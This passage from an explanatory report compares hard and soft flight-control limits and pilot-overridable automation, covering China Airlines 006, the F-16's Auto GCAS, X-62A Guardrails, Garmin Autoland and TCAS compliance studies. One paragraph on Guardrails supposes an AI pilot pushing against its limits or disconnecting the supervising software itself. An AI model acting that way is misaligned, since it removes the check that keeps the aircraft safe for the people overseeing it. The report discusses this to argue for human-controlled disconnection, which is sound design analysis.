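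The extra load can make a large difference to the height gained. In a short pull-up from level flight, an aircraft climbs roughly ½(n − 1)gt², where n is the load factor, g is 32.2 feet per second squared and t is the time since the pull began. The table gives the height gained by an aircraft four seconds from a ridge.

| Load factor | Pilot pulls at once | Pilot takes a second longer |
|---|---|---|
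| 2g | 258 ft | 145 ft |
| 2.5g | 386 ft | 217 ft |
| 3.75g | 708 ft | 398 ft |

A perfect pull-up to 3.75g gains about 320 feet more than one to Airbus's limit. Aviation Today puts the difference between life and death in most such accidents at only about 100 feet, so Rogers has a point.

However, the pilot has to reach 3.75g without overshooting, and one who spends a second finding it gains hardly more than one who pulls to 2.5g at once. A pilot who cautiously stops at 2g does much worse. Lauber repeated Airbus's argument that most airline pilots do better by pulling the stick fully back against a hard limit. On an Airbus, the computers then also retract the speed brakes. The argument is persuasive for an average pilot, but the column reports no test comparing the two designs.

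Rogers's margin also exists only when the aircraft is flying fast. The greatest load factor a wing can produce is about (V/Vs)², where V is the airspeed and Vs the stalling speed in level flight. An aircraft must fly at 1.6 times its stalling speed to reach 2.5g, and at 1.9 times to reach 3.75g. An airliner on final approach, at around 1.3 times its stalling speed, can produce only about 1.7g before it stalls. At that speed the limit on angle of attack matters, and exceeding it soon reduces lift.

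Rogers proposed a compromise, a button on the sidestick that would allow 3g when pressed once and 3.5g when pressed again. Lauber objected that another half a g could take a pilot from the edge of a stall into a full one. That objection seems to apply only if the button also relaxed the angle-of-attack limit, which it would not need to do. His other objection, which is harder to answer, was that pilots would need training on when to press the button and there were no data on which to base it. Airbus had drawn a comparison with anti-lock brakes, and Rogers replied that a pilot can switch those off.

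### China Airlines Flight 006

Supporters of soft limits often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that survived about twice the load Airbus would allow. On 19 February 1985, it was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. The following account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet when its speed changed in light turbulence. The automatic throttles reduced power and then restored it, but the outer right engine did not speed up with the other three. It flamed out about 90 seconds later, and the uneven thrust turned and rolled the aircraft to the right. Pilots normally correct this with rudder, but the autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers, so it kept turning the control wheel further left. The captain left the autopilot on, used no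 rudder and concentrated on the falling airspeed. About a minute after the flameout, the wheel reached the autopilot's limit of 22.9 degrees, and the aircraft began to roll right. The aircraft was in a 64-degree bank about a minute later, when the captain disconnected the autopilot to get the nose down faster.

The aircraft rolled onto its back, pitched almost 70 degrees nose down and fell into cloud, losing more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The pilots believed that their attitude indicators had failed. The NTSB concluded that they had most likely become disoriented and could not believe what the instruments showed. As the crew pulled back on the column, the load reached 4.8g at about 30,500 feet and 5.1g at about 19,000 feet. The flight engineer could not lift his arms, and the forces threw the relief captain to the floor. By about 14,000 feet the recorded airspeed had dropped to around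 100 knots or less, below the stalling speed of about 155 knots. The captain lowered the nose to regain speed. The aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet, and once he could see the horizon, he brought it under control at about 9,500 feet.

Air loads had torn large pieces off both sides of the horizontal tail, including 10 to 11 feet of the left side and its whole outboard elevator. The wings were permanently bent upward two to three inches at the tips, within Boeing's tolerances. The fittings that held up the landing gear had failed, two gear doors had come off, and the auxiliary power unit had broken loose inside the tail. Two people were seriously injured. The crew at first reported "Condition normal now" and continued towards Los Angeles, but diverted to San Francisco after seeing that part of the landing gear was down.

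The accident shows that a 747 can survive 5g, at least when it has burned much of its fuel, but not that the crew needed 5g. The aircraft was doing about 180 knots when it left the cloud, and at that speed its wing could produce only about (180/155)², or 1.35g. The captain therefore began the final recovery well below Airbus's limit. The earlier pulls did slow the descent, and the height they saved depends on the dive. At constant speed and with the wings level, an aircraft pulling out of a dive at angle γ loses

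height = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

For a 70-degree dive at 800 feet per second, this gives a height loss of about 3,000 feet at 5g and 7,200 feet at 2.5g. The crew had about 30,000 feet below them when the g-load first peaked, so they probably had room for the gentler pull, though a longer dive would also have given the aircraft more time to gain speed. Rogers's side can fairly reply that the crew would not have had that choice in the same dive from 7,000 feet. The crew's main difficulty was that they did not know which way up they were, and pulling hard in a steeply banked or inverted aircraft can make a dive worse. The 5g pulls also broke off parts of the tail, which the crew needed to pull out of the dive.

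Lauber argued that envelope protection would have prevented the upset. He said an Airbus A340's autopilot would have stopped holding altitude as the speed fell and descended to regain speed before anyone lost control. This is plausible, but the NTSB's figures leave some doubt. The speed was still about 221 knots when the captain disconnected the autopilot, so a protection set close to the 155-knot stall might not yet have acted. The 64-degree bank was also just within the A320's 67-degree limit. Airbus's ordinary roll control might have helped more than its envelope limits, because it actively holds the bank angle, whereas the 747's autopilot could use less than half of the wheel movement that the recorder later showed.

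Boeing's later design might have prevented the upset too. Bartley lists a function on the 777 that compensates for uneven thrust, and this function does not limit what the pilot can do. The accident is therefore better evidence for automatically compensating for a failed engine than for hard or soft limits.

The Flight 006 accident also weakens Boeing's argument about feel. The control wheel in front of the captain turned further and further left, and the NTSB thought it was the only thing in the cockpit, apart from the airspeed, that would have shown the problem getting worse. The captain was not holding the wheel, so he did not notice. The crew also reported no stick shaker during the descent, even though the plane slowed to far below its stall speed, and the NTSB could not explain why the shaker had not worked or why nobody had felt it. On the other hand, the same engine had lost thrust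 on two recent flights, and those crews had handled it without incident. The NTSB found that this crew had also had more than enough time to react. It blamed the captain for being preoccupied with the engine and failing to monitor his instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause.

### When nobody is on board

Pilots' associations do not think a remote pilot can do the same job as one on board. ALPA argues that a pilot in a remote location lacks "the necessary perspective". In ALPA's *Pushing the Needle Forward to Improve Safety* (2025), the association's president, Jason Ambrosi, calls two well-rested pilots on the flight deck an airliner's most important safety feature. ALPA's members have jobs at stake, but it is right that a remote pilot cannot feel the aircraft shake or sense a turn. A designer could fit a ground station with a control column that becomes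 harder to move near a limit, but this feedback would be only as prompt and reliable as the radio link.

Being on board also has disadvantages. The crew of Flight 006 felt every movement of the aircraft but could not tell which way up it was, and the 5g load pinned down people who might have helped. A remote pilot would have had similar instruments without the false sensations or the load. But this crew recovered after seeing the horizon, so a remote pilot would need a camera that could show it.

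A human operator may have information about the mission that the aircraft's software lacks. Suppose a drone with a minimum altitude of 150 metres is searching a valley for a missing walker. Its operator may know that the walker has just telephoned from a ledge at 100 metres, and that no other aircraft is in the valley. The drone's software has neither piece of information, so the operator has a good reason to go below the minimum. The operator doesn't need a feel for the aircraft or have to decide within five seconds, but the information must be correct. If the operator is wrong about the other aircraft, descending could cause a collision that the minimum altitude would have prevented.

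Uncrewed aircraft also encounter unforeseen emergencies, and new types may encounter more of them because their designers have less experience to draw on. But Rogers's choice between overstressing the wings and hitting a mountain is much less pressing when nobody is on board. Losing a cargo drone is expensive, and an operator might reasonably risk its wings to save it, but the people to protect are on the ground or in other aircraft. If the drone is over a town, breaking it up in the air could be worse than letting it come down in an empty field. Rogers's argument applies in full to an air taxi with passengers and no pilot, although the person who would have to judge how hard to pull up is not on board.

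Moral responsibility does not depend on being in the aircraft, so a hard limit is as unfair to a remote operator as to a pilot on board. A designer could make the limit fairer to the operator by accepting responsibility for whatever it causes. Rogers would probably still object, because the designer would have made the decision years before the flight, and the operator might be the only person able to see that it was wrong.

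## Designs that enforce a limit but let a human overrule it

An automatic recovery that the pilot can cancel is a compromise between a hard limit and a warning. It works best if the aircraft acts at the last moment, so it does not interrupt a pilot who is flying low on purpose. But the later it acts, the less time the pilot has to overrule it.

The F-16's Auto GCAS has the longest record of any such design. According to AOPA, it entered the US Air Force's F-16 fleet in September 2014, after three decades of development.

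### How Auto GCAS decides when to act

Auto GCAS carries a map of terrain heights and uses the aircraft's navigation system to work out where the aircraft is on it. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), a briefing by the project's manager at NASA, describes how the computer simplifies the map. It selects the fan-shaped or circular area that the aircraft could soon reach, divides it into bands by distance, and keeps only the highest point in each band. This produces a two-dimensional profile of the terrain. The method is cautious because it treats a peak off to one side as if it lay straight ahead.

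The computer then predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery. The predicted recovery starts with a short delay while the controls respond, followed by a roll to wings level, a 5g pull and a climb. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's weight, external stores and available thrust, and allows for errors in the map and the navigation. As long as the predicted path clears the terrain profile with the required margin, the pilot flies normally. When the path is about to touch the profile, the autopilot starts the recovery.

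The height at which this happens therefore depends on the dive. A 5g pull-up takes about 155 feet to stop a descent of 200 feet per second, but nearly 2,500 feet to stop one of 800 feet per second.

The designers also wanted the system to act later than any alert pilot would. Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot who worked on it, told Aviation Today in 2018 that tests had put the last moment for an aware pilot to react at 1.5 seconds. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the account of the 1998 tests, describes the figure as 1.5 seconds before hitting the ground. That can't be right for a steep dive, because at 800 feet per second the aircraft would have 1,200 feet left and need twice that to recover. The figure makes more sense as what Skoog calls available reaction time, the time left before a recovery would come too late. His team began its test dives with at least four seconds available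 and worked down to 1.5.

The recovery is rough. If the 1998 test aircraft was upside down, the autopilot first pushed at −1g to raise the nose towards the sky. It rolled the aircraft upright at 180 degrees per second, then built up to 5g at about 4g per second. During one such recovery, which the pilot had triggered, a data cartridge broke out of its case and hit the canopy. Once the flight path pointed clear of the terrain, the system disengaged and announced "You got it!" If the aircraft was too slow to climb well, the system also called for more power, which an unconscious pilot could not have supplied.

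### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists three requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority. First, the system must not endanger the aircraft or pilot, for example by causing a loss of control. Second, it must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets and manoeuvre in combat. Preventing collisions with the ground, the system's purpose, comes third.

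The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which accompanies an open-source version of the software, explains the order. If the system cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, because a pull in the wrong direction could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. If it cannot determine whether a collision is coming, it also does nothing, because pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, and it then prevents no collisions.

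This ranking means accepting some crashes that a system that intervened more readily might have prevented. It also creates a risk, because a pilot may come to rely on protection that has just switched itself off. The second requirement matters a great deal to fighter pilots. In the 1998 tests, a pilot who had set the system's minimum height to 50 feet flew about 200 feet above the ground at more than 520 knots, over power lines and between hills, without any unwanted recoveries. With the minimum set to 200 feet, touching it over a peak caused only a brief nudge.

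Airman Magazine reports that tests up to 2010 produced 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate would be below about one in 560, with 95% confidence. Critical systems on airliners must fail far less often than that, but this rate is acceptable in a last-resort system because the aircraft would otherwise crash anyway. Harmful recoveries in ordinary flight must be very rare, however, and counting successful recoveries doesn't measure how often they happen.

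### Twelve pilots, and one of them in detail

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. That was still the count on AFRL's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page in July 2026, but it may be out of date. Lockheed Martin had counted 12 aircraft and 13 pilots by November 2024.

One of those pilots was the student who fainted in May 2016, a foreign pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard. He was practising air combat against his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, who flew a second F-16. *Auto-GCAS at work*, a forum post that reproduces Aviation Week's account, says he lost consciousness at around 8.3g, just above 17,000 feet. The engine was in full afterburner, and the nose began to drop.

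Twenty-two seconds later the aircraft was almost 50 degrees nose down and going supersonic. Fighter Sweep, quoting the same account, says that O'Sullivan called "2 recover!" as the student passed 12,320 feet. He called again two seconds later, at 10,800 feet. By then the dive had steepened to 55 degrees and the speed had reached 613 knots. He called a third time less than two seconds after that.

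Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up. The student told NASA engineers that he thought he was waking up in bed, then heard someone screaming "recover" in his helmet and saw his own legs and the cockpit. Lockheed Martin says he added to the pull as he regained consciousness. The aircraft had dropped below 4,400 feet by the time it recovered. O'Sullivan did not know whether the student or the software had saved the aircraft until they watched the recording after landing.

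AOPA describes the margin as a few thousand feet, and a recovery can use that much. By the formula used earlier for Flight 006, a 5g pull from a 55-degree dive at 613 knots loses about 3,400 feet, before counting the roll. Waiting one more second would have added about 850 feet to that loss.

The count of saves is weaker evidence than this one case, because some of the other pilots might have recovered anyway, but its size is plausible. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* gives 34 crashes of US Air Force F-16s into terrain between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 a year. Recorded saves have averaged roughly one a year since 2014, with the system on only part of the fleet. FAA VAIL Project makes the stronger claim that F-16s with the system had flown for over eight years without any such crash, and a crash is much harder to miscount than a save.

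### How testing changed the override

Fighter pilots insisted on final authority, so the team behind the 1998 tests at first let them override the autopilot through the stick at any time. Skoog, then the Air Force's test director for the aircraft, said this had not worked, according to a magazine flight report reprinted in *Ground Collision Avoidance System*. Even a slight input in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below the minimum height. In high-g recoveries, a 0.3-second override had made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet.

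The arithmetic supports him. At a sink rate of 800 feet per second, the aircraft loses 240 feet during a 0.3-second pause. It can lose more because the autopilot then has to build up the g-load again. Going from 1g back to 5g at 4g per second takes a second, during which the aircraft averages only half of the full pull. This has about the same effect as losing another half a second, or 400 feet. A pilot who interrupted the pull near its start could therefore lose about 640 feet, while one who did so after the sink rate had fallen to 200 feet per second would lose about 160.

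The margins in the tests were often smaller than that. In one simulated blackout, the recovery began in a 55-degree dive at 530 knots and ended 280 feet above the minimum height. At that angle and speed, an aircraft descends about 730 feet per second. The flight report gives 900, which is closer to the aircraft's speed along the dive. A 0.3-second interruption at the start would have used up 220 of the 280 feet, not counting the height lost while the system re-established the pull-up.

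The team responded by locking the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery. The pilot could still pull harder, up to the limit on angle of attack, and could cancel the recovery with a paddle switch at the base of the stick or a push of 19 pounds. The lockout therefore prevented only roll and yaw inputs that would slightly spoil the recovery, which almost nobody would want to make on purpose.

It is less clear how closely the production system follows this. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR repeats Skoog's account in *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems*, but cites the same web page, so it adds no independent support. Skoog said in a 2009 briefing that the autopilot "momentarily takes control from pilot", which is consistent with a lock-out, but he gave no details of the override. Lockheed Martin confirms that the production system has an override, and the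 student's extra pull in 2016 is consistent with the rule on pitch. None of these sources shows that production F-16s still lock out roll and yaw, or that the force is still 19 pounds.

### Force, switch, mode or countdown

A good override is hard to use by accident and quick to use on purpose, but these qualities tend to conflict. The ratings below for several override methods are based on how each method works, because measured error rates are lacking.

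| Way to override | Example | By mistake | On purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force on the stick | The 19-pound push | Fairly easy, since a startled or slumping pilot may push | Very quick, with no control to look for |
| Switch | The paddle at the base of the stick | Less likely, though a clenched hand might press it | Quick, if the pilot remembers it under stress |
| Mode change | Lowering the landing gear | Unlikely in the moment, but a pilot may forget an earlier change | Usually too slow once a recovery has begun |
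| Timed consent | A countdown in which the human can stop the action | Easy, if the human misreads the prompt or misses it | Quick for someone who is watching, but the countdown itself takes time |

On the test F-16, a push above a force threshold cancelled the recovery, while the system treated a pull as assisting it. A pilot who suddenly sees the ground will pull, so this natural reaction could not cancel the recovery. That works once the wings are level, but in an aircraft that is still upside down, a pull points the nose at the ground. The 1998 account does not explain how the system treated a pull at that stage. On a Boeing, by contrast, pilots normally pass a soft limit by applying enough force to overcome the resistance.

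A pilot who switches the protection off for a landing might forget to turn it back on for the next flight. The test F-16 avoided this by linking the mode to things the pilot had to do anyway. Lowering the landing gear or opening the refuelling door put Auto GCAS on standby, and raising the gear turned it back on.

Timed consent still protects an unconscious pilot if the system intervenes when it gets no response within the set time. If it needs the human's approval to intervene, the constraint is advisory, although the autopilot can carry out the correction once approved. Both versions are too slow for a fast dive, so timed consent suits slower dangers, such as a drone drifting towards a boundary or an aircraft running low on fuel.

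Civil designers may need a more complete override than the Air Force chose. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, an FAA-sponsored report on certifying the system for small private aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) require a manual disconnect that immediately returns control to the pilot, because a faulty activation could otherwise become a serious hazard. They expect it to work like the disconnect on an ordinary autopilot. This is consistent with the 1998 findings, because the trouble then came from small stick inputs that mixed with the autopilot's commands, whereas a disconnect is a separate, deliberate act.

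LeClair and colleagues also want the autopilot to keep checking the commands it receives from Auto GCAS. It would follow an absurd command only at its normal, gentle rates, which would give the pilot more time to notice and disconnect. An F-16 pilot doesn't get that extra time, because the F-16's recovery starts so late that it has to be violent.

### Guardrails: sharing control near the limit

Auto GCAS takes over from the pilot only at the last moment, whereas Guardrails, the software that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A in September 2024, gradually reduces the pilot's control as the aircraft nears a limit. Both systems predict a backup manoeuvre from the current position and find the smallest margin along its path. This margin determines when Auto GCAS acts and, through the blending formula given earlier, how much of the pilot's command Guardrails passes on.

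Suppose a pilot near the altitude floor commands 0.5g, which would make the aircraft sink, while the backup manoeuvre commands 2g. The aircraft holds its height at 1g, and the blend gives 1g when the backup has a third of the control. If the pilot pushes harder and commands 0g, the blend gives 1g when the backup has half. With the exponential formula, the harder push brings the aircraft about 37% closer to the floor, but the aircraft still can't cross it. Pushing harder gets the aircraft lower, as it does with a soft limit, but each further push lowers it by less.

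For the altitude tests, Singletary and colleagues wanted the software to respect the limits, change the pilot's commands smoothly, restrict movement only towards a limit, and always leave the pilot some control. The test at the 22,700-foot ceiling illustrates the aim of restricting movement only towards a limit. When the pilot stopped climbing and lowered the nose, the backup's share of control fell quickly to zero, and the pilot could fly away freely.

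The combined tests were harder. In one, the pilot flew at the geofence, tried to bank into it for about 30 seconds, then turned away and got full control back. He then banked the other way and flew at the boundary again with the nose down, reaching the altitude floor at about the same time. When he pulled hard to climb away from the floor, the software let him pull but capped the command at 4g. In another run, the pilot repeated such maneuvers for ten minutes. The software kept the aircraft inside the geofence and above the floor throughout.

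Guardrails is meant to supervise AI pilots in the same way, but only a human flew these tests, and an AI may behave differently near a limit. Some controllers command more when the aircraft does not follow their commands, and such a controller would keep pushing against the limit indefinitely. The pilot also ended one of the combined tests by taking control from the software. If an AI were flying, its decision to take over would be as unverified as its other commands, so only a human or another system that engineers had checked could be allowed to disconnect the software.

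Guardrails intervenes earlier than Auto GCAS so that it can correct the flight path more smoothly. Its early intervention above the altitude floor would annoy a pilot whose job requires flying low. It is also not obviously better for an unconscious pilot, who gives no meaningful input to blend. It suits work along a boundary, such as a survey flight beside restricted airspace, where a sudden recovery every few minutes would be intolerable. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) tries to combine the two approaches in a ground avoidance system that shares authority with the pilot, but demonstrates it only in simulation.

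### The first emergency use of Garmin Autoland

An override is much easier to use when the danger develops slowly. Garmin Autoland is an emergency system for small aircraft that can choose an airport, fly there and land without a pilot. It was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, also in Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers.

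A King Air suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, told Thurber in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* quotes the company's chief executive as saying that Autoland activated by itself once the cabin altitude passed a safe level. The pilots put on oxygen masks and were not incapacitated, but heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that they chose to leave the system engaged, and it landed the aircraft safely.

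The crew could therefore have cancelled the whole automatic flight, taken back the controls, descended to breathable air and landed the aircraft themselves. They had the length of the descent and approach to decide, whereas Auto GCAS gives a fighter pilot only a second or two. But lack of oxygen can impair pilots' judgement before they notice, so the crew had good reason to leave the system in control even if they felt fine after losing pressure.

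This was one flight, and the pilots might well have landed safely without Autoland. It is still a good example of how such a design should work, because the system acted without waiting to learn whether the crew was conscious, and a conscious crew could then review its decision.

The flight also matters for the argument about cost, because it shows that an old aircraft without fly-by-wire controls can be fitted with a system that flies and lands it, at least when a suitable autopilot is available. The King Air dated from 1984, and King Air Magazine reports that Blackhawk Aerospace fitted Autoland to it in February 2025.

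### Why airliners do not have automatic ground avoidance

Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today in 2018 that they had no plans to fit a system like Auto GCAS to their airliners. Boeing said customers had shown no interest and that it "has not identified any economic or safety benefit". It expected high costs for certification, for refitting older aircraft and for retraining pilots, who learn to fly terrain escape manoeuvres by hand. It also wanted the pilot to stay in full control during these manoeuvres. A source at Airbus said the company had looked into the idea but was not pursuing it. Airbus had also found no market for a related system to prevent collisions while taxiing.

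Flynn, the test pilot, thought that adapting the system to a Boeing 737 or an Airbus would not be hard. The Airbus source disagreed, and there are technical reasons to side with Airbus. FAA VAIL Project notes that transport aircraft climb less well than fighters, so a straight pull-up may not clear the terrain. LeClair and colleagues add that certified autopilots generally command less than 2g. A 2g pull has only a quarter of the net upward acceleration of a 5g pull, so it needs four times the height to stop the same descent. An airliner's system would therefore have to act much earlier, when the crew might still be about to act, and would interfere with them more often.

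Giving the computer more than one escape route reduces unwanted activations. Slower aircraft can turn quite tightly, so a system that considers climbing turns to the left and right as well as a straight climb can wait to intervene until the last of the three routes is about to close. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) developed this approach for heavy aircraft. LeClair and colleagues flew 53 flights in a small aircraft with a commercial autopilot and found few unwanted activations. They concluded that the system may need much less g than engineers had thought. But their test software had critical deficiencies, and 61 flight hours are very few for a system that would have to avoid unwanted activations over millions of hours.

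Economics may explain the difference between air forces and airlines better than engineering does. An air force owns the aircraft, employs the pilots and, in the F-16's case, was losing several jets a year in crashes into the ground. Colonel Pete Mapes, the Air Force doctor whose research helped to revive the programme, calculated that every dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft, while Skoog's briefing put the return at 23 to 1. Either return is high enough to persuade a buyer. An airline very rarely loses an aircraft this way, so it would be paying to equip its whole fleet against an accident that it will probably never have.

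Military customers keep asking for Auto GCAS. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two types of carrier jet. Taiwan pressed the United States to speed up delivery after one of its F-16s disappeared at night on 6 January 2026. Refitting can be slow and expensive, even for fighters. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that Taiwan's older jets have analogue flight controls, so they need new wiring, structural changes and a special flight control computer. Reports from Taiwan suggest the work will not be finished until 2028. It is uncertain whether Auto GCAS would have saved the missing F-16's pilot. He had reported a computer fault that hid his flight path and altitude, and if the same fault affected Auto GCAS's data, the system might have switched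 itself off to avoid doing harm.

Boeing's concerns about cost and retraining are reasonable. Its claim that there is no safety benefit is harder to accept, because the claim is true only if airline crews already pull up reliably when a terrain warning sounds.

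## Whether pilots on board act on safety advice in time

Airline crews' responses to collision warnings are better documented than their responses to terrain warnings. The collision warnings come from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is carried by all large passenger and cargo aircraft and alerts pilots when another aircraft is about to pass too close. TCAS is a good test of advice in general, because procedures require pilots to obey it but on most aircraft the pilots still do the flying. IATA, the airlines' trade association, writes that crews "shall respond" immediately. Under FAA guidance quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that doesn't respond effectively takes the responsibility on itself.

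### How TCAS issues its advice

TCAS receives signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will reach its closest point. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, describe two kinds of advice. A traffic advisory prepares the pilots and helps them find the other aircraft by eye. A resolution advisory instructs them to change or hold their vertical speed, for example by levelling off or climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, but never to turn.

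When both aircraft receive resolution advisories, their TCAS units coordinate by radio to give compatible instructions. Once one unit selects "climb", the other must select "descend". The units recalculate every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse an instruction as the aircraft move.

TCAS times its advisories on the assumption that pilots start to respond within five seconds and then accelerate the aircraft vertically at 0.25g, or about 8 feet per second squared. At that rate, a level aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). Suppose a "climb" advisory comes 25 seconds before two level aircraft would meet at the same height. The table shows how far the responding aircraft has moved vertically by the time they would have met.

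| Pilot's response | Height change after 25 s |
|---|---|
| Starts after 5 s and climbs at 1,500 ft/min | 460 ft up |
| Starts after 10 s and climbs at 1,500 ft/min | 335 ft up |
| Starts after 5 s but climbs at only 750 ft/min | 240 ft up |
| Starts after 5 s and descends at 1,500 ft/min | 460 ft down |

Each second of delay loses 25 feet here, compared with 200 feet in the earlier example of a dive towards the ground. Londner and Moss define a near miss as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so a slow or half-hearted climb may still be enough. Descending is much more dangerous, because the other aircraft may be following its own TCAS instruction to descend.

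### EUROCONTROL's radar study

The main European figures come from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates air traffic across the continent. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used 12 months of radar recordings from core European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Transponders report each resolution advisory to the ground, so the study could compare the advisory with what the aircraft did. It kept 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. For 144 of these, the radar message did not include the vertical speed limit, which left 1,032 to classify.

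The first check came eight seconds after the advisory. A response counted as "followed" if the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed, "too weak" if it had not, "excessive" if it had gone past that speed, and "opposite" if the aircraft was moving the wrong way.

| Advisory | Number | Followed | Too weak | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 58% | 18% | 3% |
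| Descend | 122 | 25% | 65% | 6% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 11% | 42% | 5% |
| All (including three to maintain vertical speed) | 1,032 | 38% | 24% | 34% | 4% |

Crews did better when they had more time. Of the advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, they had followed 55% by the 12-second mark. In *What's Going On Up There?*, an article on the study's first edition, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) report that the share of opposite responses fell to 18%, while the share of excessive responses rose to 11%. Some of the improvement may come from excluding advisories shorter than 12 seconds.

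The eight-second check was harsh on pilots. Under TCAS's own assumptions, a level aircraft takes 8.1 seconds to reach the required climb, so a textbook response would narrowly fail. An aircraft already descending at 1,500 feet per minute would still be sinking very slightly after five seconds of delay and three of acceleration, so a textbook response to "climb" would look like a descent. Radar delays make the result even less certain, because the true interval could be as long as 11 seconds, and by then the same aircraft would be climbing at about 1,400 feet per minute.

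Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added another method, which allows for the aircraft's initial vertical speed, the five-second reaction and the 0.25g acceleration. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary last revised in March 2025, gives its results. Crews followed 55% of advisories at eight seconds and 54% at 12 seconds, and only 1% of responses were opposite to the advisory at either time. The summary does not settle which method is better and suggests checking the methods against data recorded on board.

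The 1% rate of opposite responses is probably closer to the truth than the 34% rate. About nine in ten of the opposite responses were to level-off advisories, where the check could easily count an aircraft that was still climbing, but more slowly, as going the wrong way. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) also cites 2011 data in which only 3% of responses were opposite. Drozdowski and Michalski did describe the level-off cases in 2020 as crews increasing their vertical speed, but that is hard to reconcile with the later result.

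By then, IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint notice from the international associations of controllers and pilots, had repeated the 34% figure and called the trend alarming. Even without that figure, the results are poor, because by both methods about 45% of advisories were not being flown correctly after 12 seconds.

It is harder to say how much danger poor compliance caused. Drozdowski and Michalski wrote in 2020 that the study could not determine whether safety suffered, and FlightGlobal quotes EUROCONTROL saying it was "not well placed" to judge. The vertical distance between the aircraft at their closest point also depends on what the other aircraft does and on any later advisories, and there were too few worrying cases for reliable statistics. The 2022 edition reports that this distance was larger when crews followed the advisory correctly and smaller when they did not. That is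 good evidence that the advice works, although it doesn't show how many collisions better compliance would prevent.

TCAS strengthened, reversed or otherwise changed its first advisory, without weakening it, in only about 30 of the encounters. Crews ignored or contradicted more than half of the strengthened and reversed advisories, which matter most because they mean the first manoeuvre isn't working. In coordinated encounters, one crew's compliance can make up for the other's failure, but in 84% of the encounters only one aircraft received an advisory.

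### Good and bad reasons for not complying

An earlier US radar study cited by Londner and Moss found that pilots complied with 41% of climb advisories and 59% of descend advisories. Londner and Moss analysed nearly 81,000 encounters around large American airports between 2008 and 2016. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached just 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Outside approaches to parallel runways, pilots complied with 58% of climb advisories and 69% of descend advisories.

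This test is much looser than EUROCONTROL's, so the percentages aren't comparable. A pilot who fails it has not reached even a third of the required speed after three times the assumed reaction time. The American figures are therefore better evidence that many pilots decline the advice than that they are slow to act on it.

Many pilots who did not follow an advisory had a sensible reason. On parallel approaches, only 7% of pilots complied when the advisory told them to reverse their vertical direction. They were usually descending to land, often with the other aircraft in sight on its way to the next runway, and complying would have meant abandoning the landing. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of American advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet in altitude.

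The rules on when a pilot may decline safety advice vary by country. According to Londner and Moss, American crews may decline if they believe complying would endanger the flight, or if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it. International standards allow pilots to decline only if complying would endanger the aircraft. A pilot who sees the other aircraft and does not comply may therefore be within the rules in the United States but breaking them in Europe.

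*TCAS RA Survey* summarises a EUROCONTROL survey of 3,800 pilots from 90 countries, covering the five years to 2017. Pilots most often cited visual contact with the other aircraft, which accounted for 45% of the advisories they said they had not followed. The next most common reasons were that the advisory ended before they could respond (15%) and that they were close to the ground (11%). EUROCONTROL thought that not following the advisory might be legitimate in about 38% of cases. These included the 14% in which the pilot cited terrain, a more urgent alert or the aircraft's performance, and the 24% in which the advisory was very short, false or due to closely spaced runways.

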